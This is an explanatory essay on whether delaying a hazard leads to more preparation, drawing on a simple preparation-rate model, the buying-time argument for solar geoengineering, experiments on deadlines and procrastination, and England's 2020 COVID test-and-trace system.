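# Whether time bought by slowing a hazard gets used productively

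## What it means to use bought time well

People can sometimes delay a danger they cannot stop. Governments order lockdowns to delay an epidemic, rival states agree to cap their weapons, and scientists or companies pause risky research. The usual justification is that delay gives hospitals time to add beds, diplomats time to negotiate, and researchers time to work out safeguards. But a delay can end with little of this done. The same doubt applies to proposals to pause AI development.

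A *hazard* is a source of possible large-scale harm that grows, spreads or advances over time, such as a virus, an arms build-up or a warming climate. A *slowing measure* is an action that delays a hazard without removing it. *Bought time* is how much later the hazard arrives because of the slowing measure. *Preparation* is work that lowers the harm once the hazard arrives or the slowing measure ends, and the *preparation rate* is how much of that work people complete in a given period.

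People usually prepare to some extent whether or not anyone slows the hazard. Suppose a health ministry has trained 1,000 extra nurses by the time a delayed epidemic peaks, and would have trained 900 by the earlier peak. The delay accounts for 100 of them. To test whether the time was used well, we can compare what people have ready when the hazard arrives late with what they would have had ready if it had arrived early. Counting what they did during the delay is easier, but it can give the wrong answer even in a very simple case.

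### Ten weeks, then twenty

Suppose a hazard will arrive in 10 weeks. Full protection takes 100 units of preparation, such as hospital wards or trained staff, and people complete 5 units a week, so they will have 50 ready when it arrives. If a slowing measure adds 10 weeks and they keep working at the same rate, they will have all 100 ready, 50 of them because of the delay.

Now suppose everyone hears in the first week that the date has moved, the pressure drops, and work goes on at 2.5 units a week from the start. Twenty weeks at that rate yield 50 units, the same as with no delay. Someone who looked only at the extra ten weeks would count 25 units and might well call the delay a modest success. That count would leave out the 25 units that people failed to complete in the first ten weeks.

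More generally, let $T$ be the original warning time, $D$ the bought time, $r$ the preparation rate without the slowing measure and $r'$ the rate with it. The delay leaves people better prepared only if

$$r'(T + D) > rT, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{r'}{r} > \frac{T}{T + D}.$$

With ten weeks of warning and ten weeks of delay the threshold is one half. With only two weeks of delay it is 10/12, so a drop of about 17% in the rate cancels the whole benefit. With thirty weeks of delay even a halved rate gets people to 100. Long delays can therefore absorb a lot of slack that would ruin short ones. (A short delay may also cause less slack, so it doesn't follow that longer is better.)

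The rate without the slowing measure is hard to estimate because nobody observes it, and it may not be steady. If fear of the approaching date would have doubled the rate in the last five weeks, people would have had 75 units ready without any delay, and the delay that got them to 100 added only 25. The timing of any slackening under the delay also matters. If people slacken only after the original date has passed, they end with 75 units, instead of the 50 they would have if they slackened from the start.

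This calculation covers only preparation. It leaves out the benefit of sparing people harm in the meantime, which may be large, and the drawbacks of measures such as lockdowns or treaties that delay the hazard.

### Work that money cannot hurry

In the example, more time was only one way to reach 100 units. Twice as many workers would have completed 10 units a week and finished in the original ten weeks. That holds for *parallel work*, meaning tasks that people can do at the same time. For such work, more people or money can replace time.

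If one unavoidable step in the example takes 12 weeks whatever anyone spends on it, perhaps because a trial has to run that long before its result means anything, then ten weeks of warning is too short at any level of effort. This is *serial work*, meaning steps that must follow one another, so that more people or money cannot shorten them much. A delay that makes twenty weeks available makes success possible, with eight weeks to spare. A generally slower pace may then do little harm, but if the long step starts more than eight weeks in, it will not finish in time.

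The case for slowing a hazard is much stronger when the missing preparation is serial, meaning that its steps must happen one after another. When the steps can happen in parallel, someone who wants a delay needs to explain why time is easier to get than staff and money. Sometimes there is a good reason, since there may not yet be trained people to hire at any price.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a July 2014 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses the same distinction under the name "serial depth". Existential risks are risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, and Ord wanted to know which work on them people should do early and which later. Builders need the structure of one storey before they can start the next, and deep research may work the same way, with each result depending on the one before. But Ord was less sure of this factor than of any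 other in the essay. The business examples of serial depth ran to a couple of years at most, so serial depth is a decent reason to want one more year but a much weaker reason to want twenty more.

Other parts of Ord's essay complicate the idea of a preparation rate. Early work can go into training, recruiting more people, or finding out whether everyone is working on the right problem, and each of these brings benefits for longer the sooner it happens. If people in the example spend the first five weeks only on recruiting and training, they complete nothing in that time but then work at 10 units a week. If the hazard arrives in week ten, they have 50 units, the same as they would have had without the recruiting and training. If it arrives in week twenty, they could have done 150. A delay can therefore make such an investment worthwhile when it wasn't before, even though anyone checking in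 week five would find no completed work.

However, early work suffers from what Ord called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, and the more likely that work on it now will address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. On this view, extra time is valuable partly because people understand the threat better toward the end of that time.

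### Learning by exposure

That last benefit depends on people continuing to learn about the hazard while they hold it back, and they may not. *Learning by exposure* means gaining knowledge that comes only from meeting the hazard or working with the technology itself. A slowing measure may slow this learning too. If 30 of the 100 units depend on it and the measure stops it completely, people reach 70 units in week fourteen and learn nothing more, so only the first four weeks of the delay help them.

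Some ways of slowing a hazard limit the study of it more than others. Doctors in a slow-spreading epidemic still have patients to learn from, but doctors in a country with no cases have to learn from other countries' patients. In a pause on AI development, researchers might lose access to the systems they hoped to make safe.

The limit may be severe for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The most prominent proposal is to spray fine particles (aerosols) into the upper atmosphere. Scientists quoted in CleanTechnica (2026) called it naive to expect small, safe experiments to answer the important questions about a full deployment, because ocean currents and ordinary yearly changes in cloud "will swamp the effects of any experiment". This is probably a bit too strong, since large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in much the same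 way and researchers can measure what follows. But the cooling from an eruption fades within a few years, so it is a poor guide to the effects of decades of spraying. Even a very long ban could leave some of the main questions about deployment unanswered.

### The "buying time" argument for solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is also a slowing measure, and philosophers have examined the reasoning behind it more carefully than in most other fields. The argument is roughly that warming will do grave harm within decades, but replacing fossil fuels and removing carbon dioxide from the air will take longer. Since aerosols could hold temperatures down in the meantime, it would be permissible to use them while governments cut emissions.

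This differs from an argument for keeping aerosols in reserve for an emergency. If ice sheets or forests had already passed a point of no return, cooling the planet would probably not bring them back, so the aerosols would have to be released before that point.

Neuber (2018), in *Buying Time with Climate Engineering*, put the argument into a deductively valid form, in which anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Two things follow from it at once: the deployment has to end, and it should not interfere with cutting emissions. Spelled out in full, the argument permits a climate policy that includes aerosols only if all of these conditions hold:

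- The climate goal is a desirable one.
- The policy as a whole would reach it.
- The use of aerosols is finite, with a realistic way out.
- Governments cut emissions by no less than they would under the same policy without aerosols.
- No other finite policy reaches the goal in a better way.
- No general moral objection rules it out, including the lack of any fair way for the affected countries to decide.

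The condition on emissions cuts requires the same comparison as the ten-week example. It is also hard to reconcile with the condition that deployment should end. People want the aerosols because they doubt that governments will cut emissions in time, yet they rely on those same cuts when they call the deployment temporary. And if emissions did fall fast enough to keep the deployment short, there would be much less need for it.

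A defender could reply that aerosols could slow warming without capping it, which would give farmers, cities and ecosystems longer to adapt even while emissions fell quickly. Climate modellers found that a scheme holding warming to 0.1 °C per decade would run for about 40 years if emissions fell very fast, 160 years on a middling path and roughly 800 years on a high-emissions path. The defender's argument therefore works only if emissions fall very fast, because no one can promise to maintain a programme for 160 years or longer.

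In *The deployment length of solar radiation modification*, Baur, Nauels and colleagues (2023) examined the more ambitious aim of keeping warming at 1.5 °C. They took 355 emissions scenarios that match countries' pledges up to 2030, extended each to 2500, and ran each through 600 versions of a simple climate model, which gave 213,000 possible futures. Solar geoengineering could begin in 2030 and ended once warming would have been back at 1.5 °C without it. About 5% of the futures needed none, and 15% needed more than 470 years of it.

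In the futures in which current pledges continued, with warming of about 2.4 °C in 2100, deployment lasted at least 100 years and mostly 150 to 300. Even where warming would have peaked at only about 1.8 °C, half of the futures needed between 96 and 195 years of deployment. Baur and colleagues also made generous assumptions about carbon removal, setting aside its side effects and letting some scenarios remove 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as the world now emits from fossil fuels.

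They also concluded that nobody could know at the start how long deployment would last, since that depends on later emissions cuts, how much carbon removal grows and how the climate responds when carbon dioxide falls. This is a bigger problem for the buying-time argument than the long durations themselves, because governments would have to accept that deployment will end before they could tell whether that was true.

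The amount of work needed can also grow during a delay. In the ten-week example, people needed 100 units whenever the hazard came. With solar geoengineering, each year of further emissions adds to the warming that the aerosols are masking, so a delay with weak emissions cuts ends with more work left than when it began. Stopping early would then be dangerous. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, warned in a report quoted by CleanTechnica (2025) that after a halt the climate would return close to its unmasked state within one to two decades, and that if the cooling had been large, the rapid change would probably have strong impacts.

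### Ending a delay

A strength of the argument for aerosols is its clear *exit condition*, a stated test that people must pass before they lift a slowing measure. Here the test is whether temperatures would stay within the limit without aerosols. Many slowing measures have only an end date, so they end whether or not anyone is ready.

Under a deal that moved water from farms to cities in southern California, farmers received payments for 15 years to leave land unplanted so that water would keep reaching the Salton Sea, a lake with no outlet. The parties meant to use that time to work out a permanent solution, but they never agreed on one, and the lake then faced rapid shrinking.

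Fixed dates can still work. When governments phased out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the only known substitutes for some uses were HCFCs, which did 3 to 15% as much damage. A 1992 agreement allowed HCFCs but reduced the permitted amount nearly to zero over 25 years, with ten more years for servicing old equipment. Firms argued for extensions as the deadlines approached, but the schedule largely held. It gave firms enough time to recover their investments, and they had good reason to expect chemists to develop harmless substitutes in the meantime.

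A measure that ends when someone passes a test has the opposite weakness to one that ends on a set date. If nobody does the preparation, nobody passes the test, and the supposedly temporary measure stays in force.

### Does relief weaken the will to act?

The best-known objection to buying time is that people who feel safer do less. Economists call the general problem moral hazard: protection from a risk makes people take less care to avoid it. Something like it happened on the Colorado River, where seven US states were negotiating a plan for sharing water in a drought. Researchers who followed the talks found that a wet year reduced the urgency and made cooperation harder. (Whether individuals do less when they have longer is a matter for experiments on deadlines.)

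The objection does not depend on complacency. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, pointed out that when economists add solar geoengineering to their standard models of climate policy, the recommended course is to cut emissions more slowly. These models weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Slower cuts are cheaper because power stations can run to the end of their working lives and workers have longer to retrain, and the aerosols prevent part of the damage that would otherwise justify faster cuts. From the results of one such model, Clark estimated the extra emissions at about 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or some 15 years of emissions at today's rate.

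Nearly everyone who writes on the subject agrees that solar geoengineering should not "delay" emissions cuts, but Clark argued that they mean different things by it. Some mean that cuts should not fall below the level that is cheapest overall once the technology exists, and others mean the level that would have been right without it. A third, purely predictive reading compares cuts with what governments would have done without the technology. Measuring preparation requires this predictive kind of comparison. A government that prepares less than it otherwise would have fails that test, but it could still be acting sensibly by its own reckoning, because it has taken part of the benefit of the slower hazard as lower costs.

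Clark objected that this shifts the burden to later generations, who would have to keep up the aerosols until they had removed their predecessors' carbon dioxide. Capturing 30 billion tonnes a year, an upper-end figure, directly from the air could take about 300 exajoules of energy a year, more than half of current world use. Clark left open whether anyone should ever deploy the aerosols and objected only to using them as a reason to cut emissions more slowly.

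Part of the reply to the objection is that it is hard to find evidence that hearing about climate engineering weakens support for cutting emissions. In April 2024, 2,509 Americans took a survey on climate policy, and a random half first read a balanced description of aerosol spraying that included its risks. Reading it made no detectable difference to their average support for emissions cuts. A trial on Facebook with about 340,000 people likewise found that messages about climate engineering mostly did not change their support for an environmental charity. Some people may even take such proposals as a sign of how bad climate change has become, and want faster cuts.

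This is decent evidence about how the public reacts to hearing of an option, but much weaker evidence about how governments and companies would behave after decades of actual cooling, which is what the objection is mostly about.

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, used a laboratory game in which each player gains by leaving emissions cuts to others. They varied how well solar geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Having the technology in the game generally raised cooperation on cuts, but players cut significantly less as it became more effective and more certain. Those who stood to gain most from it tended to reduce their efforts, while those it threatened did more. A laboratory game is very different from a century of climate policy, but the pattern is worrying for anyone buying time because it suggests that a slowing measure weakens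 effort most where it works best.

The inequality from the ten-week example completes the reply, because it shows that a delay can still be useful despite some slackening, as long as the rate stays above the threshold. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how far the rate falls and where the threshold is, and both may differ a lot between an epidemic, a treaty and a research pause.

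### The questions to ask of a case

To judge whether people used a particular delay well, one has to answer five questions.

1. **How long was the delay?** This means the bought time, which can be shorter than the period for which the measure was in force, or longer.
2. **What was it for?** The purpose that people stated at the start is the better guide, since it is easy to find one afterwards that fits whatever got done.
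3. **What did people build in it?** Trained staff, equipment, agreements and research results count if they lower the harm when the hazard arrives. Plans and announcements count for little until someone carries them out.
4. **What would they have built anyway?** Nobody can observe this directly. Rates of work before the measure, existing budgets and similar places that had no delay can each give an estimate, usually a rough one.
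5. **Why did preparation go further, or fail to?** Relief is one possible cause. Others are a long serial step that started too late, learning that the slowing measure cut off, and staff who were too busy running the measure to prepare for its end.

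## Experiments on whether people use longer deadlines

Researchers can test whether people use extra time by giving some longer than others to finish a task, though they can't run a similar experiment by delaying an epidemic for half a population. In several such experiments, the people with more time got less done. But the tasks were small, and hardly anyone needed the extra time.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to fill in and return a long questionnaire. Of the students given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. Three weeks is about four times as long as five days, so the total would have held steady if the daily rate of returns had dropped to about a quarter, but it dropped to a sixth. Tversky and Shafir reported the experiment in *Choice under Conflict* (1992), a paper on why people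 defer decisions.

*Procrastination and the non-monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion* (Knowles, Servátka and colleagues, 2022) collects similar results before reporting a new test. When the economist Dmitry Taubinsky invited people to take a survey, 59% of those given two days completed it, compared with 42% of those given 21 days. People even put off treats. They were more likely to use a café or cinema voucher that expired in two or three weeks than one that lasted six weeks or two months.

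Five days is already plenty of time for a questionnaire, so these experiments measure how much people slow down when given extra time that they barely need. This makes the effect easy to see, but provides little evidence about whether a delay would help people who would otherwise run out of time.

### A week, a month or no date

In 2014 Knowles and colleagues wrote to 3,276 people picked at random from New Zealand's electoral roll. Anyone who spent five minutes on an online survey would earn $10 for a charity. A third of the letters set a deadline of about a week, a third set one of about a month, and a third mentioned no deadline.

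| Deadline | Letters delivered | Replies | Response rate | Replies in first three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,063 | 70 | 6.6% | 34 |
| One month | 1,066 | 59 | 5.5% | 21 |
| None | 1,070 | 89 | 8.3% | 41 |

The difference in replies between a one-month deadline and no deadline is fairly well supported. The difference between one week and one month is only 11 replies, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about three times in ten. Knowles and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but their regression grouped the data by mailing, and three mailings are too few for that method to be reliable.

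Setting no deadline worked best in the New Zealand experiment but worst in Tversky and Shafir's. The New Zealand letter may have reminded people to respond if they left it on a table or stuck it to a fridge. People may also treat a request to help others differently from a chance to earn $5.

A Danish charity sent more than 50,000 emails and text messages offering to match donations made by a deadline that ranged from two to 34 days away. The length of the deadline made no clear difference to donations, and people mostly gave promptly or not at all.

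### Why people put things off

*Present bias* means giving more weight to immediate burdens and benefits than to later ones. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit worth 10 at a later date, and someone counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Doing the task today is worth 5 − 4 = 1, while doing it tomorrow is worth half of 10 − 4, or 3, so tomorrow looks better. The same is true every day until the last, when doing the task is still worth 1 and the only alternative is never doing it, which is worth 0.

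Present bias of this kind delays a short task without preventing it. It does more damage to a job that takes weeks, because the last day is too late to start. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) worked out that people who don't foresee their own procrastination may put substantial effort into starting a project with several stages and then never finish it, when the later stages take more effort than the earlier ones.

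People who put off even a short task can forget to do it. Taubinsky sent some people reminders, which raised completion by 31 percentage points for those with 21 days and by 15 points for those with two days. With reminders, about 73 or 74% of each group completed the task, so reminders removed nearly all of the longer deadline's disadvantage.

Forgetting explains the New Zealand results less well. People given a month were already replying less in the first three days, before many of them could have forgotten the letter. Present bias also doesn't explain why people with no deadline replied most. Knowles and colleagues suggested that people normally feel they should respond promptly to a request for help, but take a distant deadline as a sign that there is no hurry. They offered this as speculation because they had not designed the experiment to test it.

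Some other evidence points the same way. Fox, Chandler and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach*, reviewed research on deadlines for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of basic research. In one experiment they describe, online workers chose urgent jobs over less urgent ones that paid better. In another, farmers in India had six months to save 5,000 rupees. They were six times as likely to manage it if the six months ended in December as if they ended in January, apparently because a date in the next calendar year felt further off. (An effect that large from a single study deserves some caution.)

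### Breaking up the time

If a distant deadline leads people to slack, an obvious remedy is to set nearer ones along the way. The best-known evidence for this is Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In their first study, 99 professionals on a course at MIT each had to write three short papers. One class was given evenly spaced deadlines and averaged 88.8, while the other chose its own deadlines and averaged 85.7. Most people in the second class set themselves earlier deadlines than they had to, even though they would lose marks for missing them. But Ariely and Wertenbroch randomised whole classes, so some other difference between the two could explain the grades.

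Their second study randomised 60 students, who had three weeks to proofread three dull texts for 10 cents per error found. Students with a deadline each week found the most errors, those who chose their own dates came next, and those with only a final deadline found the fewest. The three groups reported spending 84, 70 and 51 minutes on the work, respectively.

*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) did not reproduce this result. It appeared in July 2026 in *Psychological Science*, which had also published the original paper. The researchers registered their plan in advance, doubled the pay and recruited 120 people, 40 for each type of deadline. The type of deadline made no measurable difference to errors found, lateness or earnings. Fifty-one people never handed in even the first text, whereas everyone in the original study finished all three.

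A 2024 preprint of the replication also described oddities in the original data. A careful proofreader should do well on every text, and in the replication, performance on different texts was correlated at above 0.8 in every case. In the original data, the correlations were mostly weak and sometimes negative. The researchers took this as a further reason to doubt the original result, though they did not establish how the pattern arose. Their own sample could have missed a small benefit from deadlines, but probably not one as large as first reported.

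Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a different task. They paid New York students to put long lists of meaningless letter strings into alphabetical order, each list in a single sitting of at most two hours. Some 81 students had a week to do one list, and 197 had two weeks to do three. Many chose to set themselves binding deadlines, but deadlines did not raise the number of lists that students completed. Students were overconfident about finishing, and anyone who left a list until just before its deadline and then found it harder than expected lost the payment. (The preprint presents this explanation as its own authors' earlier argument, so the two negative results probably come from overlapping teams.)

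Bisin and Hyndman also estimated how much of the delay came from present bias, which about 30% of students probably had. With a single list, these students behaved as if later rewards were worth 23% of their value. When Bisin and Hyndman counted attempts as well as successes, that estimate rose from 23% to 62%, so much of the apparent procrastination was students trying and failing. With three lists the bias disappeared, perhaps because a series of similar tasks leads people to make a plan.

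The largest task in any of these experiments was 75 hours of study over five weeks, and weekly targets did not help more students reach that total either.

### Grant proposals without deadlines

NSF ran a much larger test, mainly to reduce its reviewers' workload. From April 2015 four of its earth-science programmes dropped their twice-yearly deadlines and accepted proposals at any time. They received 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the first 11 months without deadlines, according to figures quoted in *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016). Other programmes followed, and Fox and colleagues found that submissions fell by between 35% and 63%, with no sign of recovery in later years.

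For NSF this was a success. It still had its budget to spend, so each applicant had a better chance of funding, and scientists who skipped a proposal may have used the time for research. But NSF had also hoped for better proposals. In a notice to marine geologists, it said scientists would have more time to build collaborations and "think more creatively without the pressure of a deadline".

The evidence on quality is mixed. The share of proposals with review scores in the top category rose from 13% to 15% in engineering but fell from about 29% to 22% in biology. Even in engineering, if the number of proposals fell by 35%, the low end of the range, the number of top-rated ones fell by about a quarter. Scientists with unlimited time therefore seem to have held back good proposals along with weak ones.

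Fox and colleagues rated all of NSF's internal studies as weak evidence of cause, because they compared programmes before and after the change without a sound comparison group. In biology, demand for grants halved over the 2010s, but NSF removed the deadlines only in 2018. The sudden drop in earth science is harder to explain without the removal of deadlines. Still, a fixed date twice a year reminds people to apply as well as limiting when they can, and removing it is a more drastic step than moving it back.

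### From questionnaires to governments and laboratories

Almost all the tasks in these experiments took one person minutes or hours, and people lost little by not doing them. Nobody had to hire staff, get a budget approved or wait for another team's results, while a health ministry short of hospital wards has a real use for ten more weeks. The experiments are a reason to expect that some of those weeks would go unused, but they don't show how much.

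The causes of delay probably don't all apply equally to organisations. Forgetting should matter less in an organisation with calendars and people whose job is to chase progress. Taking a distant deadline as a sign of low urgency could matter more, because an organisation has to divide money and staff between that problem and others with nearer deadlines. Present bias has a political counterpart when one government pays for preparation and a later one gets the benefit, though no experiment here tested that.

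Studies of groups and institutions are fewer and mostly weaker. Fox and colleagues cite a finding from the 1980s that work groups switch from discussing a task to doing it about halfway through the time available, however long that is. If larger institutions do the same, extra time lengthens the discussion as well as the work. A group that had twenty weeks for the twelve-week step in the earlier example, and began it at the halfway point, would finish two weeks late.

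In a sample of 5,516 proposed rules, US agencies completed 80% of those with a deadline set by Congress and 66% of those without one. This is consistent with deadlines helping institutions finish things, but Congress may well set deadlines for the rules that it and the agencies already care about most. In peace negotiations, arbitrary deadlines did not make an agreement more likely. A randomised trial with journal referees provides stronger evidence about professionals. Referees given four weeks to review a paper took less time than those given six, though reviewing a paper is a task for one person rather than an institution.

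People in these experiments also knew from the start how long they had, whereas a slowing measure usually moves the date for people who are already preparing. They might keep working at the old rate because they have already hired staff and begun carrying out plans, or they might be so relieved that they turn to something else. None of these experiments tested which is more likely.

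## Test and trace in Britain and the United States, 2020

In the spring of 2020, Britain and most American states closed much of public life to slow the spread of COVID-19. They hoped to reopen with a working system of *test and trace*, which means testing people to find infections, tracing the contacts of those infected and getting both groups to isolate. Unlike the people in the deadline experiments, the officials who built these systems badly needed the extra weeks. England's system grew quickly and cost billions of pounds, but the country was back in lockdown by November.

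Tracing has to be fast because people are most infectious about three days after they catch the virus and, by one estimate, a third to a half of infections come from people who have not yet developed symptoms. In *Witness Statement of Professor Christina Pagel*, Pagel (2025) wrote that tracers had three to four days after a person fell ill to get their contacts to isolate. Pagel, who applies mathematics to health services at University College London, belonged to Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who pressed for better tracing throughout the pandemic. The statement is therefore not neutral, but most of its figures come from official data, large surveys or the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines government spending for Parliament.

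The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. To get it there, tracing has to prevent a share of infections greater than

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

Studies that Pagel cited found that effective or partly effective tracing lowers R by 30 to 60%. To bring R down to 1 from 3, roughly its level before anyone took precautions, tracing would have to prevent 67% of infections, which is beyond that range. If R were already 1.3, tracing would have to prevent only 23%. So tracing had a chance of averting a second lockdown only if milder restrictions provided most of the reduction in R.

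### From warning to lockdown

Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but no coordinated network of laboratories to use it widely, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the public inquiry's findings on testing. On 18 February the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) heard that Public Health England, the agency then responsible for tracing, could cope with five new cases a week, and perhaps 50 if it expanded.

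Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month". Her *Module 2 Report* explains that scientific advisers knew by then that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing more serious illness there than official figures showed. Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case 80% of the population would catch it. They could also see that Britain was unable to test and trace on the scale a pandemic would require, yet none of the UK's four governments did enough to fix this.

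Britain had done little to slow the virus by February 2020, so that month gave it advance warning rather than time bought by slowing the spread. Failing to use it still reduced what the delay gained by lockdown could achieve, because officials had to spend the first weeks of lockdown on laboratory work they could have started beforehand.

On 12 March, England stopped testing and tracing in the community and kept its tests mainly for hospital patients, at a time when laboratories could do only around 5,000 tests a day. Officials told people with symptoms to isolate and left them to warn their own contacts. Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. By the end of the month South Korea, which has a smaller population than Britain, was processing 20,000 tests a day and returning results within 6 to 24 hours.

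Hallett concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Such an estimate has to come from a model, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* says that the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented modelling in that report. Hallett suggested more tentatively that if governments had introduced milder restrictions while cases were still few, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary.

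Testing then grew fast under a public deadline. On 2 April, when Britain was doing about 10,000 tests a day, Matt Hancock, the health secretary, promised 100,000 a day by the end of the month. The government counted about 122,000 for 30 April, although roughly 40,000 of those were kits it had posted out and no laboratory had yet processed. Even without those kits, daily testing had grown about eightfold in four weeks.

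The deadline probably helped, though testing was also easier to expand from such a low base. But the target covered only the number of tests, so officials could meet it without returning results quickly or tracing any contacts. England did not resume tracing for the general public until 28 May, when the first wave was nearly over. The NAO and three parliamentary committees later called this late start a key failing.

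### A quiet summer

The NAO found that, in its business case for the new service, NHS Test and Trace, the government justified the expense mainly by "the avoidance of a second national lockdown", while accepting that tracing alone could not suppress the virus. The prime minister had promised 25,000 tracers who could follow up 10,000 new cases a day. England had 56 million people, so this was about 45 tracers per 100,000.

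The NAO found that early on, in mid-June, the call handlers had work for about 1% of their paid hours and the health professionals for about 4%. In August the government cut the number of call handlers from 18,000 to 12,000 and assigned some of the rest to work with local councils.

Idle tracers in June were not necessarily a waste, since a country that expects a second wave needs spare staff before it arrives. The service also had its best chance of success while infections were low. A Swiss study found that tracing could catch up to 60% of infected contacts when the virus was rare but fewer than 25% at the peak of an epidemic. New Zealand also expanded its tracing while it had few infections. In July the Office for National Statistics estimated from a household survey that England had around 2,000 new infections a day, so the 25,000 tracers were more than enough. But other parts of the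 system were already performing badly.

Many people with COVID-19 never entered the test-and-trace system. In a survey of more than 70,000 people across 2020, 57% of those who developed symptoms did not ask for a test. In a separate government survey, about 80% did not. Only about half of people could name the three symptoms that were supposed to prompt a test. Britain's list was shorter than those in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. SAGE considered lengthening it in September but feared that people with ordinary colds would use up the tests.

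For most of 2020, tracers reached only 60 to 70% of the non-household contacts whom infected people named, short of the 80% target. Tracing mattered most for these contacts, because people usually know when someone they live with is ill.

Too few people isolated. When the service surveyed contacts in August and September, 59% reported isolating. The government offered no money to people who would lose wages by staying at home, although its advisers repeatedly recommended such support. Germany, Portugal, Slovenia and Sweden gave people in isolation 80 to 100% of their normal pay.

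England introduced a £500 payment on 28 September, four months after the service began, together with fines for people who failed to isolate. Only people with low incomes who also received benefits qualified for the national scheme, about 4 million in all, and they had to apply afterwards. By March 2021 officials had rejected about two-thirds of applications. By April 2022 some 322,000 people had received the money, and another 250,000 had received support from local schemes.

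In August, ministers also announced that they would abolish Public Health England and merge its work on infectious disease with Test and Trace in a new agency. Senior public health staff then had to carry out a reorganisation while preparing for a second wave.

### September to November

In September children went back to school, many adults returned to work and the usual autumn colds began. Far more people had a cough or a fever, and although laboratories could process about 240,000 tests a day by then, there were not enough. Dido Harding, who ran Test and Trace, told MPs that three to four times as many people might be seeking tests as could get them, judging by calls and website visits.

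SAGE, Independent SAGE and the Academy of Medical Sciences had all stressed over the summer that the country would need fast, accessible testing by autumn. The National Audit Office later criticised Test and Trace for failing to prepare for the rise in demand.

The shortage slowed everything that came after the test. The share of community test results that came back within 24 hours fell from 59% in July to between 7 and 10% in the key weeks of autumn. By mid-October tracers were reaching only 44% of new cases within a day, against a target of 80%. In September the median time from a person's first symptoms to tracers reaching their contacts was 123 hours, or just over five days, so contacts typically heard from tracers a day or two after the useful period had ended.

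Laboratory capacity reached about 500,000 tests a day by the end of October, roughly five times its level in late May. But by then about 50,000 people in England were catching the virus each day, some 25 times as many as in July.

On 21 September SAGE advised the government to consider a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown of about two weeks. Its scientists estimated that a strict one could set the epidemic back by about 28 days. The delay is twice as long as the lockdown because, if infections fall for two weeks as fast as they had been rising, they take another two weeks to return to their starting level. SAGE also judged that test and trace was having only a marginal effect on the spread of the virus, and expected that effect to shrink unless the system grew as fast as the epidemic and people got more help to isolate.

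The government chose milder measures. A week before SAGE's advice, it had limited gatherings to six people. It then made pubs close early and, from mid-October, put each area under one of three tiers of local restrictions. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, more than six weeks after the advice. By then the share of people infected had risen more than fivefold.

Hallett thought that a circuit-breaker in late September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have avoided it. She called the autumn failures "inexcusable", because advisers had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic and governments had better data and more tests by then. Scotland's government, which had the same warning, responded to outbreaks quickly with strict local measures, and Scotland got through the autumn with a lower peak and no nationwide lockdown.

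Tracing was doing little, but it works better when infections are low, so a circuit-breaker might have made the existing system useful again. The 28 days gained would also have brought Britain closer to vaccination, which began in December.

### How much the tracing achieved

The NAO estimated that testing identified 44% of the people in England who caught the virus between late May and early November, and that tracers reached 32%. These figures probably overstate the service's effectiveness, since the 44% includes hospital patients, whose contacts had usually been at risk for days already. The service lost more people at each later step. The table below combines the figures Pagel collected for contacts outside the household.

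| Step | Share succeeding | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Tracers reach the infected person | 32% | 32% |
| That person names at least one contact | 80% | 26% |
| Tracers reach the contact | about 65% | 17% |
| The contact isolates | 59% | 10% |

So only about one in ten of these contacts would have isolated after a call from the service. The figure is rough because the percentages come from slightly different periods and the calculation assumes that people named all their contacts. It also leaves out people who isolated without hearing from anyone. But it helps explain why SAGE thought the effect was marginal.

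The multiplication also shows that more testing alone could not have fixed the system. If tracers had reached half of all infected people instead of 32%, the final share would have risen from 10% to about 15%. Persuading 90% of contacts to isolate would have had almost the same effect. Other modelling that Pagel cited suggests isolation matters even more. In that modelling, tracing half of contacts with fully effective isolation did substantially more than tracing all of them with half-effective isolation.

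Some of the later improvement in the official figures came only from a change in counting. From November 2020 the service counted everyone in an infected person's household as reached once that person agreed to tell them to isolate. The share of contacts reached then rose sharply, but the share reached outside the household did not approach 80% until spring 2021.

An accident provides better evidence of what tracing did. Between 25 September and 2 October, Public Health England moved test results into its system using an old spreadsheet format with a limited number of rows, and the results that did not fit were left out. Almost 16,000 people who had tested positive still got their results, but tracers learned about them up to a week late.

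Some areas lost many more cases this way than others, apparently by chance. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared later infections and deaths across those areas. They found that, over the following six weeks, properly traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths than cases that tracers initially missed. In an early version of the study, they estimated that the error caused more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 deaths.

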